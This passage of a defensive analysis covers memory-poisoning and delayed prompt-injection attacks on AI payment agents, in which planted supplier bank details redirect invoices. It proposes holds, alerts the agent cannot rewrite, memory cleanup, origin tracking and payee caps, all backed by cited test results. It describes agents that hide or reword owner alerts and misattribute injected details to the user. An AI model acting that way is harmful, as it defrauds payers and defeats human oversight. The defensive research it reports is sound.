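An attacker who got false details into a standing order or approved-vendor list could be paid repeatedly without a new approval for each payment. At $400 a month, that would be $4,800 in a year. But Aion's customers set up the standing orders themselves, so the attacker would have to mislead a person when the order is set up.

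Other companies let users choose whether to require approval, or always require it. Fintoc, a payments company, recommends that customers turn on human confirmation for agents using its tools, which can move money. QuickBooks's assistant can prepare payroll but runs it only when the user approves.

Some trials are giving agents a larger role. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a project by BILL, Visa and Billtrust in which agents complete payments that the buyer has already approved. PaymentsJournal's *AI Agent Completes B2B Supplier Payment in Visa and LianLian Trial* describes an agent that compared suppliers, placed an order and paid within set limits. When an agent chooses the supplier, a planted preference could be as useful to an attacker as a false account number, because the payment details would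 be correct for the chosen supplier.

### Why not inject the instruction and pay immediately?

If an agent can pay a new recipient today, an attacker has little reason to plant an instruction that takes effect next week. In the invoice example, the immediate attack succeeds 25% of the time and the delayed one 1.25%. Unit 42 found web pages designed to make agents spend money, and these were also meant to work immediately.

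Waiting doesn't defeat an approval requirement either, because a payment is no easier to steal after a month in the queue. An attacker could also bypass the agent and send false bank details to an employee, as invoice fraudsters already do.

This is a good reason not to expect many delayed injections soon, but it is less convincing for an agent whose powers are likely to grow. Arvanaghi recommends giving a new agent read-only access while a company plans its workflow, then letting it prepare payments. If an attacker planted false bank details by email during the first stage, when the agent could not make a payment, they could still be in its memory when it started handling invoices. No published test seems to have followed an agent through such a change, but researchers could easily run one with a harmless marker in place of the bank details.

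## What would a delay on an agent's actions need to withstand a patient attacker?

The company with the invoice agent used a 24-hour wait on new payees and an alert to the owner. Without the alert, the wait only halved the attacker's success rate. A better design has to meet all five conditions against an attacker who can plant text weeks ahead and influence what the agent tells its owner.

| Condition | How a patient attacker defeats it | Requirement |
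|---|---|---|
| The delay starts | Uses a payee that is already trusted | Delay both the granting of trust and its first large use |
| The owner is told | Gets the agent to hide or reword the alert | The payment service contacts the owner directly |
| The owner recognises the threat | Makes the payment look like an ordinary bill | The alert shows where the bank details came from |
| The owner can cancel in time | Leaves text that makes the agent ask again | Cancelling also removes the payee and the planted text |
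| No undelayed route exists | Uses another of the agent's tools | The delay covers any value leaving the owner's control |

These five requirements are inferences from the thefts and tests described earlier. Researchers have tested some of them, but there seems to be no published test of all five on a working payment agent.

### Delaying trust and its first large use

A second hold on the first large payment would give the owner another alert, as it would with payees that human thieves add early. In the invoice example, if misses were independent, an owner who misses one alert in ten would miss both only 1% of the time, and thefts would fall from 12 to about one per 1,000 agents. If half the owners who missed the first alert also missed the second, thefts would fall to about six per 1,000.

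A company should recheck stored bank details before it adds a supplier to the agent's approved-vendor list or lets a read-only agent start making payments, because both steps also grant trust.

The payment service is the best place for the delay because every tool that moves the owner's money has to go through it, whereas agent software can delay only the tools it knows about. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's tools in advance into reversible and irreversible ones, and block the irreversible ones while unconfirmed notes are pending. They acknowledge that a fixed list can't handle an action that becomes irreversible later, such as a refund that settles. An approved expense claim should also count as value leaving, even though the agent doesn't make the payment itself.

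### An alert the agent can't rewrite

DBS sends alerts to the contact details already on file. This works well against a human thief, but an agent that manages the owner's inbox could delete an emailed alert. The payment service should therefore send alerts to an app or phone the agent can't reach, and accept replies only from there.

The alert also needs more than a name and an amount. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information an owner needs to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. A request to pay a regular supplier £11,000 looks fine if the company owes that amount, but much worse if the alert also shows that the account number came from an email last month and that the last four payments to the supplier went to a different account.

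Software can find some of this. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a check that runs just before the agent acts and searches the outside text the agent has read for passages that support details such as an address. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes another check that lists the source of each detail, with an extract, and includes sources the agent read but didn't cite. Agents sometimes follow an instruction in a document and attribute the detail to the user, so an agent's own explanation is weak evidence.

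A payment service can't normally see what an agent has read, so the agent's developer would have to supply records of it in a form the agent can't edit. The extract shown in the alert is the attacker's own writing and may be reassuring, so the alert should put the sender, the date and any mismatch first.

### Cancelling the cause as well as the payment

If the owner cancels the payment but the false account number stays in the agent's memory, the agent may again ask to pay that account when the next invoice arrives. An owner who misses one alert in ten would have about a 72% chance of missing at least one of 12 monthly alerts, if the misses were independent. Cancelling therefore has to remove the payee, the planted note, the email it came from and any later notes based on it.

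Agents are unreliable at this kind of cleaning. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model on 310 cases. In one example, a supplier's PDF contains a payment procedure that expires on 30 June, but the agent saves it without the date and sends a July payment to the wrong account. Across all combinations, the planted text persisted in 84% of cases and the full attack worked in 50%.

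The researchers then asked the agents to clean up, without telling them which memory was malicious. The agents removed the malicious content in 86% of the poisoned cases, but they both removed it and kept all the required genuine memories in only 56%. One memory system, A-MEM, produced both the best result (93%) and the worst (21%), depending on the agent software and model used with it.

Deleting the memories an agent used may leave copies elsewhere. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on 150 cases of poisoned, outdated or otherwise faulty memories. After they deleted the memories the agent had retrieved, the error returned in 43% of the cases that had first seemed fixed. Redoing most of the agent's earlier work cut this to 7% but took about four times as many model calls as their standard method. Their repairs also can't undo effects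 outside the agent, so the bank has to remove the payee.

Marking a note as cancelled is even weaker. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with an old policy and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies, always ranked the old one higher, and led agents to take the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

*memorywire* (2026) compared seven procedures for cleaning up an agent's memory and found that deleting everything from an untrusted source worked best. But no automatic procedure could remove an instruction mixed into a genuine memory without destroying the genuine part. If the attacker has planted false bank details for a supplier, a sensible fallback is to stop the agent from paying that supplier until a person has re-entered the correct ones. This works even if a copy of the false details survives.

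### What should happen during the wait?

Time alone does little against text planted in an agent's memory. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, put up to eight unrelated sessions between planting the text and using it, and unprotected agents still carried out the attack in 51–61% of runs. A one-day delay on a transfer only postpones the theft if nobody examines the request in the meantime.

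An unanswered request should therefore fail. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a hold in which a timeout counts as a rejection. Some legitimate bills would go unpaid while the owner was on holiday, so the company would need a second approver.

The company or payment service could use the wait to make three checks. The first is where the bank details came from, which software can look up if the agent keeps good records.

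Another option is to run the agent again without its stored memory and see whether it makes the same request. This run should also exclude the suspect email, since some of Leong's models went back to the original document when they couldn't read their notes. *AgentSentry* (2026), a separate project from Agent-Sentry, describes a related method that repeats the agent's step with the user's request masked or the outside content cleaned.

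If the agent no longer requests the payment when it is rerun without the email, the email caused the request. But the same would happen if an honest new supplier had emailed its bank details, so a rerun can show that a request depends on outside content, but not whether that content is true.

The remaining check is to ring the supplier, which can settle this, though the company has to find a new supplier's number independently. The call takes someone a few minutes, which is reasonable for £11,000 but not for every small bill.

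### Tracking where a stored detail came from

Origin tracking labels stored information with its source and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the information. Judging information by its wording is a poor substitute, because an attacker can earn a high trust score just by sounding confident, according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026).

Louck's design labels information by the channel it arrived through. A note the agent makes from an outside email stays untrusted, however harmless it looks. The agent can't use an untrusted account number for a payment unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user gives one-time approval for that exact payee and amount.

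Louck tested this on eight models with attacks that disguised where the information came from. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 47% against a defence that followed links between notes, and never against the new design. The last result follows almost directly from the rule if the labels are correct. When Louck let the attacker compromise two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

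Every honest action backed by two trusted sources went through, but every one without them needed the user's confirmation. A new supplier's bank details will often lack two trusted sources, so the owner would still have to check them.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which earlier notes each new note is based on. In one test, an agent summarised an outside supplier's document in one session and used the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 runs without a defence, and in none with MemLineage.

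The researchers also ran six banking tests on an agent they had deliberately made easy to fool. All six attacks worked without the defence and none worked with it. When the software refused the bad payments, the agent completed two of the six legitimate tasks. When the software instead replaced the attacker's payee with the one from a trusted bill, the agent completed four. Replacing the payee is promising for invoices, but six tests are a very small sample, and the researchers supplied the trusted bill data themselves.

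The label can also get lost. In Ouyang and Hou's simulations, this happened when the agent didn't record where the material came from, or when it had summarised the material five times and the recorded link to the source had become too weak. Stricter settings prevented both failures, but one setting also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

A cruder rule would treat everything from a session as untrusted once the agent had read one outside page. *AgentKernel* (2026) rejects this as unusable because it would make most of the agent's memory unavailable. Labelling each item separately is more practical, but an attacker may be able to write text that obscures where an item came from.

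A hold also leaves time for slower checks. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads an agent's logs afterwards to trace outside influence, including influence that passed through memory. It did substantially better than an earlier tracking system on 400 scenarios. With a 24-hour hold, a company could run such an audit before the money left.

### How many honest payments would be held?

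There seems to be no published fraud rate for payments by agents, so suppose that one in 10,000 is fraudulent. If *p* is the fraud rate, *h* the share of honest payments held and *f* the share of fraudulent ones held, then:

Honest payments held per fraudulent one = h(1 − p) / (f × p)

The table applies this to a service that handles a million agent payments a month, 100 of them fraudulent. The shares of payments held and the approval rates are invented.

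| What the service holds | Honest payments held | Fraudulent payments held | Honest per fraudulent | Fraudulent requests owners approve | Thefts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 999,900 | 100 | 9,999 | 80% | 20 |
| New payees and first large payments | About 30,000 | 90 | 333 | 40% | 54 |
| Only those of the above with bank details from outside that match no trusted record | About 3,000 | 75 | 40 | 20% | 60 |

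On these assumptions, the narrowest rule catches the fewest fraudulent payments but stops the most thefts, because owners read its alerts more carefully. Under the middle rule, an owner who gets ten alerts a month would see one about a fraudulent payment roughly every three years. If only one payment in 100,000 were fraudulent, all three ratios would be about ten times higher.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about coding agents, describing a reviewer who reads five requests carefully but clicks "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. Some users stop reading requests altogether, and in 80 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), people had let the agent act without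 asking.

Even people who are asked can choose badly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions case by case accepted 40% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. If owners approved fraudulent payees that often, there would be 50 thefts per 1,000 agents in the invoice example instead of 12. A company might take more care with £11,000 than a study volunteer would, but the assumption of one missed alert in ten looks optimistic.

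### Would narrow permissions be simpler?

For many companies, it would be enough to let the agent pay only existing payees. The agent then can't add an attacker's account, however persuasive the attacker's planted text is, and the protection doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert. Mercury's official connection already has this limit. It suits a company that adds a supplier twice a year much better than one that adds twenty a week. A person who adds payees by copying details from the agent's records could still copy false details.

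Users may also set the limits badly. In an early sample of 94 people from the same permissions study, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result is still a reason for payment services to offer strict default limits.

Permissions and delays work well together because they fail in different ways. Suppose the agent can add payees but can send each new one at most £2,000 in total until a person confirms the bank details with the supplier. In the invoice example, if every alert failed, 125 thefts of £11,000 would cost the 1,000 companies about £1.4 million. The cap would reduce that to £250,000. The cap has to apply to the total because a monthly cap of £2,000 would let a patient attacker collect the full £11,000 in six months.
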